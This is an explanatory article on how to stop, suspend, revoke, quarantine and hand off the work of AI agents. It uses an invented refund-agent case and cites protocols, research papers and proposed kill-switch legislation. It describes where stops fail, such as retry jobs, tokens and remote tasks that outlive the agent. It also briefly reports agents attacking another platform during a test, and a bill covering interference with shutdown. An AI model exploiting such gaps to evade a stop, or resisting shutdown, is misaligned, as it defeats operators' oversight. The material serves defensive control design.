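# Stopping, suspending and revoking the delegated operations of AI agents

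## What can keep running after an AI agent is stopped?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. A chatbot drafts a letter on request, whereas an agent can also look up the address and send it. Users usually state the goal and let the agent choose the steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, counts this freedom among the main reasons agents are hard to keep within bounds: an agent may discover which services it needs only after it has begun, and permission for one route to the goal might not cover another.

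An AI agent's model only produces output. Ordinary code called the runtime reads that output, recognises requests to use a tool, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. A tool is any function or service that the runtime can call, from a calculator to a payments system. In *Agentao* (2026), a published runtime design, a proposed tool call goes through planning, a permission check and a confirmation step before it runs, and calls to independent tools can run at the same time. An agent may therefore have several actions under way when someone stops it. It may also have started sub-agents, which are further agents that each take on part of the work.

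In delegation, one party grants an agent some of its authority, and the agent may pass part of it on. For example, a shop gives its agent the right to pay refunds, and the agent gives a sub-agent the right to read order records. In software, this authority often takes the form of an access token, a string of characters that an authorisation server issues and that other services accept as proof of what the holder may do. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can use it.

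Two open protocols standardise the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, links an agent to tools and data. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) dates the latest version to 28 July 2026. The application that contains the agent, called the host, enforces security policy and user consent. According to the MCP architecture page, the host creates one client for each tool server, which may be a process on the same machine or a remote service. This difference matters for stopping an agent, because an operator can kill a local server but can only send requests to one that someone else runs.

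Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers tasks that one agent (the client) hands to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A assumes the receiving agent is opaque. The client gets a card describing that agent, an identifier for the task and the task's states, such as submitted, working, completed or canceled, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The receiving agent will often call its own MCP servers to do the work, and the client cannot see those calls.

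Often, one program decides that an agent may no longer act and another has to prevent the action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture based on this split but reports no measurements. The control plane consists of the services that hold policy and issue instructions. The agent's work does not pass through it, so it cannot block a payment on its own. That takes an enforcement point, a component that can refuse an action before its effect happens. An effect is a change outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent e-mail or a written record. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places the effect at the commit point, after which the tool cannot undo the action by itself. An example is the request that captures a payment. To stop an action, the enforcement point must refuse it before the commit point.

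A system can also record a restriction correctly but fail to enforce it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The written policy states this limit, but the system issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and cannot detect that Alice was the only permitted recipient. Either the mail service must check the restriction itself, or another component must enforce it before the request reaches the service.

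### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. The agent runs in a container, a packaged program that the operating system keeps apart from other programs. It reads a complaint, checks the order and pays the refund through a payment company's tool. Every call to that tool goes through the shop's gateway, and the agent presents an access token with each call. When a refund fails, for example because the payment company is briefly unavailable, the agent adds it to a list. An hourly job in a second container retries the refunds on the list, using a copy of the same token. Claims for damaged parcels go by A2A to a delivery company's agent, which assesses each claim and pays the customer compensation on the shop's account.

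The agent starts refunding the wrong orders, and the support manager wants to stop it. She issues a control instruction, which is any message intended to change what an agent may do or continue doing. Stop, cancel, suspend, constrain, revoke, quarantine and hand off are all control instructions, but each is meant to do something different. Her instruction may pass through seven hops before it takes effect.

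Some of these cases involve crossing a boundary. A privilege boundary separates processes or accounts that hold different rights within one system. A trust boundary separates parties or systems that cannot command or fully verify each other.

| Hop | What it is | In the shop | Boundary crossed on the way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator console | The screen or command line where a person issues the instruction | The support manager's dashboard | None, since the route starts here |
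| 2. Control plane | The services that hold policy and issue control instructions | The service that records what each agent may do | Privilege: the manager may ask for a change, the service may make it |
| 3. Broker | A service that stores messages and passes them between senders and receivers | The shop's message queue | None here, because hops 2 and 3 share an account; trust, if another company hosts the broker |
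| 4. Gateway or sidecar | A gateway is a shared service through which agents' calls pass and which can refuse them; a sidecar is a helper process that checks and forwards the traffic of one agent or service | The gateway in front of the payments tool | Privilege: the gateway can refuse calls, and the agent has no right to alter its rules |
| 5. Agent runtime | The code that runs the agent's loop and starts its tools | The main process in the agent's container | Privilege: the agent's account has fewer rights than the control services |
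| 6. Operating system | The software that runs the process and can end it | The machine that runs the container | Privilege: from an ordinary program to the system's core |
| 7. Tool provider | The party whose service performs the effect | The payment company and the delivery company | Trust: the shop can send requests but cannot command |

The route branches after the control plane, and few instructions cross every hop. An order to kill the process can go from the console through the control plane to the operating system (hops 1, 2 and 6). If the manager withdraws the permission to pay refunds, the new policy may travel through the broker to the gateway (1 to 4) without passing through the agent. A cancellation of one parcel claim might go through the runtime, which made the claim, to the delivery company (1, 2, 5 and 7). If the runtime is already dead, the control plane needs its own route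 to the delivery company. Once the cancellation arrives, it is inside a second organisation with its own control plane, brokers and runtimes, none of which the shop can inspect.

### Killing the process

The manager takes the most drastic option and kills the agent's process. The operating system correctly reports that the process has ended. The model will choose no more actions and no new refund will start from that container, but four things remain after the process ends.

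The container is dead, but the copy of its token in the retry job's settings is still valid. Revoking the token with the server that issued it fixes this, although services that have stored the result of an earlier check may go on accepting the token for some time.

The retry job still runs on the hour after the agent is stopped, because it has its own container and schedule. If its list contains refunds that the agent ordered wrongly, the job will pay them. Somebody has to pause the job at the scheduler and set the list aside for review. Revoking the token would make the job's next payments fail, provided the gateway or the payment company checks the token each time. But the job and its list would remain, and if an engineer later gave the job a new token, it would try to pay the old refunds again.

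The delivery company's task also continues, because its agent accepted the claim before the kill and needs nothing further from the shop's agent to finish it. Cancelling a task through the A2A protocol requires the task's identifier, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the current version. *Airlock* (2026), which sets out the built-in stop controls of several frameworks and protocols, finds no operation in A2A that cancels all tasks at once. So if the refund agent kept its task identifiers only in memory, killing it before cancelling the tasks destroys the shop's list of what to cancel. The shop can rebuild the list by asking the delivery company for its tasks, at most a hundred per page, or avoid the problem by storing each identifier outside the agent when the task begins. Some cancellations may return an error because the task has already reached a final state.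 Compensation may then have gone out, so the manager should check.

Lastly, the payment company has accepted one refund that it has not yet paid. The request left the shop before the agent was killed, and the payment company can complete it without the agent, and perhaps without the token. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. Stopping such a request takes the cooperation of the service that holds it.

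### Carriers

The four survivors have something in common. Each is a carrier: anything through which authority outlives the process that obtained it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word a little more broadly, for any object that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority, and their list is a good one to search by. It contains

- tasks, including remote ones, and child processes (programs that the agent's process started);
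- delegated credentials and open sessions;
- records in a queue and retry records;
- timers and cron entries, which start a program at set times;
- webhooks, addresses at which software accepts incoming messages and reacts to them;
- reservations, and operations that a provider has begun.

Webhooks are easy to miss because they do nothing until somebody else sends a message. A2A lets a client register one to receive updates on its task. If the delivery company's agent reports a rejected claim to that webhook, and the shop's software responds to rejected claims by starting a new refund agent, the work the manager stopped will start again without anyone ordering it. Turning off this automatic response belongs on the same checklist as pausing the retry job.

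The carriers can be hard to find. Sharma and Shah note that conventional traces may record every call without showing which actions happened under which delegation. They propose attaching an identifier for the delegation, and for its parent, to the work as it moves between components. The manager could then search for everything that descends from the refund agent's authority, instead of relying on somebody to remember that the retry job exists.

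Not every surviving process should end. The delivery company's agent has to keep serving other shops, so the stop should end only the work it does under this shop's withdrawn authority, rather than a whole process or machine.

### True reports, continuing effects

This is difficult in practice because each hop can accurately report success while effects continue. Zhu and Wang build their argument on a case similar to the shop's. An agent has placed a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with a provider. The controller then receives a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into an effect. The reply showed only that one endpoint had accepted or attempted a cancellation, the revocation invalidated only one named token, and the exit ended only one process.

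This is a constructed case, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs. The paper also describes a small test suite, run without any live provider. The two runs that only cancelled the work let an already scheduled effect through, while two runs that withdrew the authority and installed a check at the point of effect blocked it.

Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, a page in the agent framework's manual, warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel and does not prove that an active worker has stopped. *Airlock* quotes the MCP rule that the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Khan found that, even inside a single runtime, tools could still take effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. His minimal test programs contained no model, so they are good evidence that the software itself allows this, but they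 don't measure how often it happens.

Work can keep running after a stop even in a carefully designed system. Many cancellations are cooperative, meaning that the running code has to notice the request and shut itself down. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* page, the protocol's Ruby toolkit does not forcibly end a tool's code, and long-running tools check at intervals whether they should exit early. A tool cut off halfway through a database update might leave an incomplete record. Some remote work will have become irreversible before the cancellation arrives, and Zhu and Wang accept cooperative cancellation as necessary for that reason. They object only to treating the acknowledgement of a cancellation as proof that the work is closed.

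Collecting more acknowledgements can still miss work that is under way. Zhu and Wang imagine two providers, one of which reports that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, while the other reports that it has nothing waiting just before it accepts that message. Both reports are true when made, but neither one accounts for the message. To detect such work, the providers have to compare records and check that each message one has sent is one the other has received and dealt with.

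## What do stop, cancel, suspend, constrain, revoke, quarantine and hand off each promise?

The support manager may not know what the single red button on her dashboard was designed to do. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines and systems, Perez (2026) finds that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state. Machinery standards are more exact. One kind of stop cuts the power immediately, while another brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. The refund agent can stop in either way. The operating system can kill it immediately, which may leave a payment that the shop never recorded, or the runtime can finish recording the current refund and then exit, which takes longer and works only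 if the runtime is healthy.

Designers also use the words differently. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting agents' states, calls an agent with reduced permissions "sandboxed" and one waiting for an operator's review "under-review". Perez uses "hard stop" to mean revoking a system's identity and authorisations, which might leave its process running. The table gives each instruction one meaning.

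| Instruction | Acts on | Reversible? | Work in flight | Whose cooperation it needs | Evidence that it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent's process | No; starting again creates a new process | Local work ends, perhaps halfway; requests already sent continue | The operating system for a kill, the runtime for an orderly stop | The process has gone and nothing has restarted it |
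| Cancel | One task | No; the client must submit a new task | Whoever runs the task tries to end it, but may finish it first | The party running the task | The task's final state, and the provider's record of what it did |
| Suspend | A run or a process | Yes, by resuming | No new steps start; calls under way may finish | The runtime, or the operating system if it freezes the process | Saved state exists and no new calls reach the gateway |
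| Constrain | A delegation: what the agent may do | Yes, by a new grant | Calls that have passed the check go ahead | Every enforcement point on the agent's routes | Each enforcement point refuses a harmless test call outside the new limit |
| Revoke | A credential or a delegation | No; the issuer must grant authority afresh | Requests that a service has accepted may continue | The issuer, and every service that accepts the credential | Those services refuse the old credential |
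| Quarantine | The agent's network connections; its memory and files stay intact | Yes, by release after a review | Local work cannot reach outside; remote work continues | The network, gateway or operating system, but not the agent | Outgoing connections fail, and investigators can open the preserved copy |
| Hand off | Ownership of a task | Only by another handoff | It passes to the new owner, including anything whose outcome is unknown | The old owner's records, the new owner and the enforcement point | The record names one owner, and the enforcement point refuses the old one |

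The manager will usually need several of these. To end the wrong refunds, she might suspend the agent, revoke its token, pause the retry job and cancel the open parcel claims.

### Suspending

A cancellation is a request to whoever runs a specific task, such as one parcel claim, to end it. A suspension pauses the agent and keeps what it needs to continue. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which a pause saves the agent's state at the point of interruption and produces a token for resuming from there.

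The agent's credentials usually stay valid too, because it will need them when it resumes. In the shop, the retry job can therefore keep paying refunds during the manager's review unless she also pauses that job or has the gateway refuse refund calls. By Khan's definition, an operator who pauses a run for approval may reasonably expect that none of the effects under control happens between the pause and the decision. In his tests, frameworks that ran several calls at once did not meet this expectation.

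A suspension also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. In the five-plane design, a pause can have a time limit, after which the agent resumes. That may be sensible while a slow security check completes, but the refund agent would start issuing wrong refunds again if the manager didn't answer in time. Sharma and Shah apply a safe default, set in advance by policy, when a request for approval goes unanswered. For payments, the default should be to stay suspended.

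### Constraining and revoking

Constraining an agent lets it continue with fewer permissions. The five-plane design calls this "narrow" and applies the smaller set of permissions at every later check. Suppose the manager lowers the refund limit from £200 to £50. A refund of £150 that passed the gateway a second earlier still goes ahead, because the gateway won't check it again. The new limit also has to reach every component that makes such checks, including the one that issues credentials, or the agent's next token may carry the old limit.

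Constraining a running agent requires services to keep checking its authority after it starts. If they check only a broad credential at the start, a new limit has no effect. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should decide authorisation at each tool call, which they acknowledge is an old principle in computer security.

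Revoking withdraws authority but may leave the process running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, compares it to a person ending an agency relationship at common law, and notes that it need not depend entirely, or at all, on the AI agent's cooperation. But if the manager only revokes the refund agent's token, the agent will keep ordering wrong refunds and adding each refusal to the retry list.

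One fix is to distinguish a refusal from a delay. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) does this with two outcomes. "Hold" means that required facts are missing, and the same action may continue once they arrive. "Reject" means that reliable facts confirm a violation, and unrelated evidence cannot turn it into a pass. The system has to store which outcome it chose. In the shop, an outage at the payment company would lead to a hold, while a revoked token would lead to a reject, and the retry job should drop the rejected action. The manager should still suspend the agent, because it has no useful work to do without the token.

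### Removing an identity

None of the seven instructions necessarily removes the agent's identity, the registration by which other systems recognize it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning. Revocation ends the agent's active session, while de-provisioning permanently removes its identity and everything that identity entitles it to. The paper warns that a compromised identity that is only revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships. In the shop, the token would no longer work but the refund agent's account would remain, and whoever controlled that account might be able to obtain a new token.

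In the procedure South and colleagues describe for companies, the central identity service deletes the agent's identity, which invalidates the associated credentials. Ideally, it does this through SCIM, a standard protocol for creating and removing accounts across systems. The service then notifies every connected organisation so that each can remove the agent from its access lists. Anything the agent owned, such as stored data, must be transferred to a new owner or taken out of service. SCIM was designed for people's accounts, and its extension to agents was still an experimental draft when the paper appeared.

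Removal suits an agent that is compromised or has reached the end of its life. A faulty refund agent that engineers expect to repair tomorrow needs suspension and revocation, not removal. Before deleting an agent's identity, the shop should transfer any open parcel claims, because otherwise the delivery company may have no recognised party to ask about them. The shop should also keep its own records of what the agent did. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), an earlier paper by Sharma and Shah, calls for a final audit record whenever an agent terminates.

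Because revocation can arrive late, South and colleagues also suggest credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations. If the refund agent's token is good for twenty refunds and the shop counts refunds made with the retry job's copy toward the same total, the agent and the retry job together can issue at most twenty refunds before the revocation takes effect.

### Quarantining

Quarantine is for an agent whose behaviour or data the operator no longer trusts, for example after a suspected prompt injection, in which hostile text in a document or message redirects the agent. It cuts the agent's connections but preserves its memory, files and logs for investigation. Killing the process would also cut the connections, but it would destroy anything held only in memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change their own memory and skills, recommends quarantining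 an agent and recording where its data came from and went before deleting anything. It acknowledges that the studies it cites motivate its requirements for recovery but do not prove them.

*Agent Status Protocol* lists "quarantined" separately from "sandboxed" and "under-review", but allows the agent to set its own status. A status label does not close any connections, so a component outside the agent has to do that. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says its own Sentry design, which monitors agents from outside the machine they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

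Cutting the connections also prevents the refund agent from cancelling its parcel claims, so the control plane would have to send the cancellations, as it would after a kill.

### Handing off a half-finished refund

Suppose the agent has asked the payment company to refund £80 and has received no answer. It has not yet updated the order or written to the customer. The manager wants a clerk to take over.

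1. Stop new work on the refund. The runtime starts no further steps for this order, and the scheduler pauses the retry job. If the shop has a monitor that launches a replacement agent whenever the first one falls silent, an engineer switches it off too. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers the shutdown of agents under test, says to disable any task of this kind before stopping the agent.
2. Record the state. The record needs the order number, the amount, the identifier of the payment request and the steps still to do. It should give the outcome of the payment as unknown, because "failed" would invite the clerk to pay again.
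3. Transfer ownership. The clerk accepts the task, and the control plane changes the owner from the agent to the clerk in a single update, which fails if somebody else has changed the record in the meantime. The clerk does not act yet.
4. Withdraw the old holder's authority. The gateway begins to refuse calls about this refund from the agent and from the retry job, and someone checks that it does.
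5. Resume. The clerk asks the payment company about the request. If it has paid, she updates the order and writes to the customer. If the request is pending, she waits. If the company has no trace of it, she sends it again with the same identifier, so that the company can recognise a duplicate should the first request turn up.

The last step is there to satisfy another clause of Khan's contract, that each intended effect happens at most once when work resumes.

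If the clerk skips step 4, the refund has two owners, the clerk and the retry job. The retry job can send its payment while she is sending hers, and the customer then receives £160. The identifier prevents this only if both requests include it and the payment company checks it.

A refund can also end up with no owner. If the shop withdraws the agent's authority before anybody accepts the task, the customer waits for money that nobody is sending. This is harder to notice than a double payment because no component reports an error. The clerk therefore accepts the task before the agent loses its authority, and any task that nobody accepts within a set time should trigger an alarm and go to the manager.

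Where a service must continue, *Safe AI Evaluation* has a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. The service and the refund can move at different times, so neither needs two owners at once. The replacement takes all new complaints as soon as it is ready, but the £80 refund does not move until step 4.

### Which instruction wins?

Two people may send conflicting instructions, or one person may send the same instruction twice because the first had no visible result. The control plane can handle both cases by recording three facts about each task: its condition, its remaining permissions and its owner. An action goes ahead only if the condition is "running", the permissions cover the action and the request comes from the owner. Constrain and revoke change the permissions, and hand off changes the owner. Stop, cancel, suspend and quarantine change the condition, as do "resume",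 which ends a suspension, and "release", which ends a quarantine.

| Condition now | Suspend | Resume | Quarantine | Release | Stop or cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Suspended | No change | Quarantined | No change | Ended |
| Suspended | No change | Running | Quarantined | No change | Ended |
| Quarantined | No change | Refuse | No change | Suspended | Ended, evidence kept |
| Ended | No change | Refuse | No change | Refuse | No change |

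"Ended" means that the control plane will authorise nothing more for the task, though a remote provider may still be working on it. A release leads to "suspended", so somebody still has to decide whether the agent should run. Five rules go with the table.

- When instructions conflict, the more restrictive one wins: stop over quarantine, quarantine over suspend, and suspend over resume. The machinery standard that Perez cites has a similar rule, under which an emergency stop "shall override all other functions".
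- A resume cannot undo a revocation. It changes the condition and leaves the permissions alone, so an agent that resumes after losing its permission to pay refunds still cannot pay them until someone grants the permission again.
- Repeating an instruction is harmless. For this to be true, each instruction has to name a result rather than a change. "Set the limit to £50" can arrive twice without damage, but "halve the limit" cannot, and a button that toggles between suspended and running is worse.
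- Constraints add up. If one person limits refunds to £50 and another limits them to damaged goods, the agent may pay only refunds that meet both conditions.
- Each reason for a suspension needs its own resume. If the manager and the fraud team have both suspended the agent, the manager's resume should lift only her own hold. The control plane has to store the holds separately, and a repeated message must not create a second hold for the same reason.

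The enforcement point also needs a way to recognise late or reordered messages, or an old resume could lift a newer suspension.

Sharma and Shah's proposal shows why the condition and the permissions should be separate. In their lifecycle, "terminated" is final, while "escalated" is a pause for a decision by a person or an independent authority. Work may go straight from "escalated" back to "executing". That step alone would let an agent continue even if it had lost its authority during the pause. A separate rule prevents this by requiring a valid chain of authority for any consequential action. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a more mechanical safeguard in NVIDIA's OpenShell runtime, which invalidates an agent's old credentials and issues new ones whenever its sandbox restarts.

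Perez examined forty instruments of AI governance, from statutes to company frameworks. He found that seven contain binding requirements to stop, but none of the forty gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

### Undoing effects

None of these instructions takes money back from a customer. Once an action has passed its commit point, the shop needs compensation, meaning a new action that offsets the earlier one. If the agent has refunded the wrong customer, the compensation is a reversing payment.

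A rollback combines compensation with a return to an earlier saved state. The usual method is the saga, which divides a long task into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. For a refund, the steps might be to mark the order as refunded, pay the customer and send a confirmation. To roll back, the shop works backwards from the last step, sending a correction, reversing the payment and restoring the order record.

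Some steps cannot be fully reversed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* sorts actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit permission before any non-compensable action. Restoring the order record is easy. The payment may be only partly compensable, because the customer may have closed the account. Nobody can unsend the e-mail, and a correction only adds a second message. When a call under way cannot be cancelled, *Agent Operating Systems* calls for a record of the compensating actions or a limited plan to repair the damage.

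Before compensating, the shop has to find out whether the effect happened. The payment company may have accepted a refund but not yet paid it, in which case the shop needs to cancel it. If the shop sends a reversal instead and the company then drops the refund, the customer is charged for money they never received. Compensation can also conflict with other work. For example, a clerk may already have agreed with the customer that the money will come off the next order. The five-plane design treats concurrent compensation as an open problem and relies on checking for conflicting changes before compensating.

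Somebody also needs the authority to compensate. In the same design, a policy that authorises an action also authorises its compensation. But the manager has just revoked the refund agent's access to the payments tool, and she would be unwise to restore it, because the agent chose the wrong orders and could also choose the wrong reversals. A clerk or a separate program can make the reversals with narrower permission, for example to reverse only the payments on a list that the manager has approved.

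The agent's own records need repair before it resumes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* would extend a rollback to memory, summaries, search indexes, cached plans, permissions and files shared with other agents. If the shop reverses a refund but doesn't correct the agent's memory, the agent may tell the next customer who complains about that order that the money has already been sent.

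## Who may order a stop, and across which boundaries does the order bind?

The support manager can suspend the refund agent because the shop's control plane accepts her instructions, but the delivery company has no reason to make its control plane accept them. Even for software that runs inside one company, it may be unclear who may order a stop. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* leaves open whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down AI built into business software. Often each of them can stop something different.

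Suppose the shop rents its machines from a cloud company (the platform host) and pays a developer for access to the model. Six parties then have some power over the wrong refunds.

| Party | What it can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Support manager, who delegated the refunds | Suspend the agent, or withdraw the permission she granted, through the dashboard | Kill a process or rewrite the gateway's rules |
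| Shop's engineers, who operate the agent | Kill the agent, pause the retry job, refuse refund calls at the gateway | End the delivery company's task, or recall a refund that the payment company has accepted |
| Platform host | Shut down the shop's machines or its whole account | Pick out the wrong refunds, or reach the parcel claims |
| Delivery company | End its own agent's work on a claim, refuse new claims | Stop the refund agent |
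| Payment company | Refuse the shop's requests, drop a refund it has not yet paid | Stop the refund agent or the retry job, which may go on asking |
| Model's developer | Refuse the shop's requests to the model, so that the agent gets no next step | Stop the retry job, which uses no model, or a payment already requested |

The host and the developer have blunt powers. If the shop's control plane runs in the same cloud account as the agent, a host that closes the account also removes the service that should be cancelling the parcel claims. The developer might cut the agent off after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment. Both powers are useful as a last resort, for example if the shop has lost control of its own systems.

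Across a trust boundary, the shop can withdraw what it granted, refuse traffic or request a cancellation, but it cannot end the delivery company's process. The effect of a withdrawal depends on how compensation is paid. If the delivery company charges it to an account that the shop controls, the shop can close that account to new charges. If the delivery company pays from its own funds and bills the shop monthly, the customer may still get the money, and the withdrawal only affects which company bears the loss.

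*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments into three tiers by how far an organisation's control extends. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and has what the paper calls unilateral reach over the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none has that reach. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The framework distils existing research, so it helps an organisation classify its deployments but does not measure how often stops fail in each tier.

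The shop's refund agent and retry job are under singular governance. If the agent had started a sub-agent on the shop's machines and the sub-agent kept running after the agent stopped, the engineers could find that process and kill it. The parcel claims are under federated governance at best, so if the delivery company's agent has sub-agents, the shop can only ask about them. An unknown agent that contacts the shop over the internet belongs to the third tier. For such agents, the shop can only follow the advice that Jason Rebholz, who runs an agent-security company, gave IT Brew, which is to control its own agents and keep outside ones from abusing its systems.

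### Putting the stop into a contract

A contract can oblige the delivery company to do what the shop cannot make the company's software do. It should say who at the shop may cancel claims, how the delivery company recognises those people, how quickly the company must act, and who pays for compensation that goes out after the notice. The contract should also oblige the delivery company to pass the cancellation on to any subcontractor. But contracts are enforced by people and courts, so if the delivery company's agent ignores the notice, the payment will still go out, and the shop may recover its money months later.

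*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to close part of this gap. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a register links each AI agent to one or more identified legal persons. Contracts and other legal instruments governing the agent have a machine-readable form that is cryptographically tied to the agent, and software evaluates them when the agent acts. In the shop's case, the delivery company's agent could check the current contract before paying each claim, and the check would fail once the shop had withdrawn the authority to pay.

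Such a check works only where somebody has installed it, and the paper lists participants outside the framework among its limits. Its open questions include the register's governance, supporting legislation, a formal threat model and empirical validation. The proposed architecture would make a contractual withdrawal enforceable between companies that have joined it. A delivery company that has not joined would still have only the ordinary contract.

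### Who in the shop may give the order?

Suspending and restoring an agent should be separate permissions, because mistakes in them have different consequences. If someone wrongly suspends the refund agent, customers wait longer for their money, but if someone wrongly restores it, money leaves the shop's account, perhaps for good. The shop can therefore let many people suspend the agent and only a few restore it. No agent should have the right to restore itself or another agent.

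| Instruction | Who may give it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the refund agent | Anyone on the support shift, alone | The support manager, after an engineer confirms the repair |
| Revoke the agent's token | The engineer on call, alone | The manager and an engineer together, through a new grant |
| Suspend every agent in the shop | Two people from different teams | Each agent's own manager, one agent at a time |
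| Suspend under emergency access | One named person, alone | The people who may normally restore that agent |

Requiring a second person to approve a broad stop protects the shop's other work. For example, one of its agents may screen orders for fraud, and if that agent is suspended, the shop must either hold every order or ship unchecked ones. The rule also delays the stop, so an engineer waiting for a colleague's approval should still be able to suspend individual agents, starting with those that move money. The control plane should count these suspensions, because fifty in a minute have the same effect as a broad stop that only one person has approved.

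Emergency access is a separate account for times when the second approver is asleep or the shop's login service has failed, so it does not depend on that service. If the account can only suspend operations, a thief who obtains it cannot pay refunds or lift anyone else's restrictions. Each use should alert several people at once and lead to a review the next day. The shop also has to test the account from time to time, or it may discover during an emergency that the password has expired.

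A thief could still do harm with an account that can only suspend, because a forged stop is a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to the people who need it. Enforcement points must therefore verify who sent an instruction before acting on it. The delivery company must do the same, or an impostor could cancel genuine claims. The manager could cause the same disruption by picking the wrong agent from a list, so the dashboard should show her what will stop, and what depends on it, before she confirms.

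A correct stop can also reach too many people. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. A shop whose refund agent ran on one of those models would have lost its refund service during the suspension unless its engineers had prepared a second model or a team of clerks to take over.

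Anthropic's stop was too broad because the company could not identify the users the order covered. The shop can avoid the same problem among its own agents by giving each one a separate identity. If the refund agent and the fraud-screening agent share one account, cutting off the first also cuts off the second. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, recommends in IT Brew that companies inventory their agents and divide them into small groups, with an identity for each agent's workload.

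### What the law requires or proposes

The "stop" button that Perez discusses comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people assigned to oversee them can interrupt them. The article gives those overseers no power over another company's agent. A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring.

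General duties of care may also matter. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that no responsible director could approve an agent unless its authority was limited and revocable, because the law weighs the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. This is the paper's reading of existing law, not a court's ruling on agents. In a related pending case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

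The most detailed U.S. proposal for a stop is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July. It would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, provided the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would therefore not cover the shop, though it might cover the model's developer.

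A covered company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup.

The department could order any of these actions in proportion to a "covered incident". That term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also includes a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill sets no minimum harm for this last category, so the department would have wide discretion. The company would carry out the order itself. The department would get no direct access to the developer's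 servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

Under the bill, the company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the department must then verify this through an audit, operational data, an inspection or another forensic review. The company must also preserve the model and its operational records, much as an operator does in a quarantine. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

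A company that considers the order mistaken must obey it before objecting. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. If the department does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Requiring companies to obey first makes sense when a system is dangerous, but a mistaken order could keep a service offline for days before anyone outside the department reviews it.

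Even an order carried out perfectly would leave some of the refund agent's work running, such as the retry job, because the required actions apply only to the developer's system and access to it. The bill would require the developer to notify users where practicable, and a notified shop would at least know to look for such work.

Any order also depends on someone detecting the problem and tracing it to a system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

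The House bill might not apply to a repeat of that incident, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The exclusion makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and should not trigger a federal emergency each time they succeed. But that reason no longer holds once an agent under test affects another organisation, and the bill has no separate rule for such a case.

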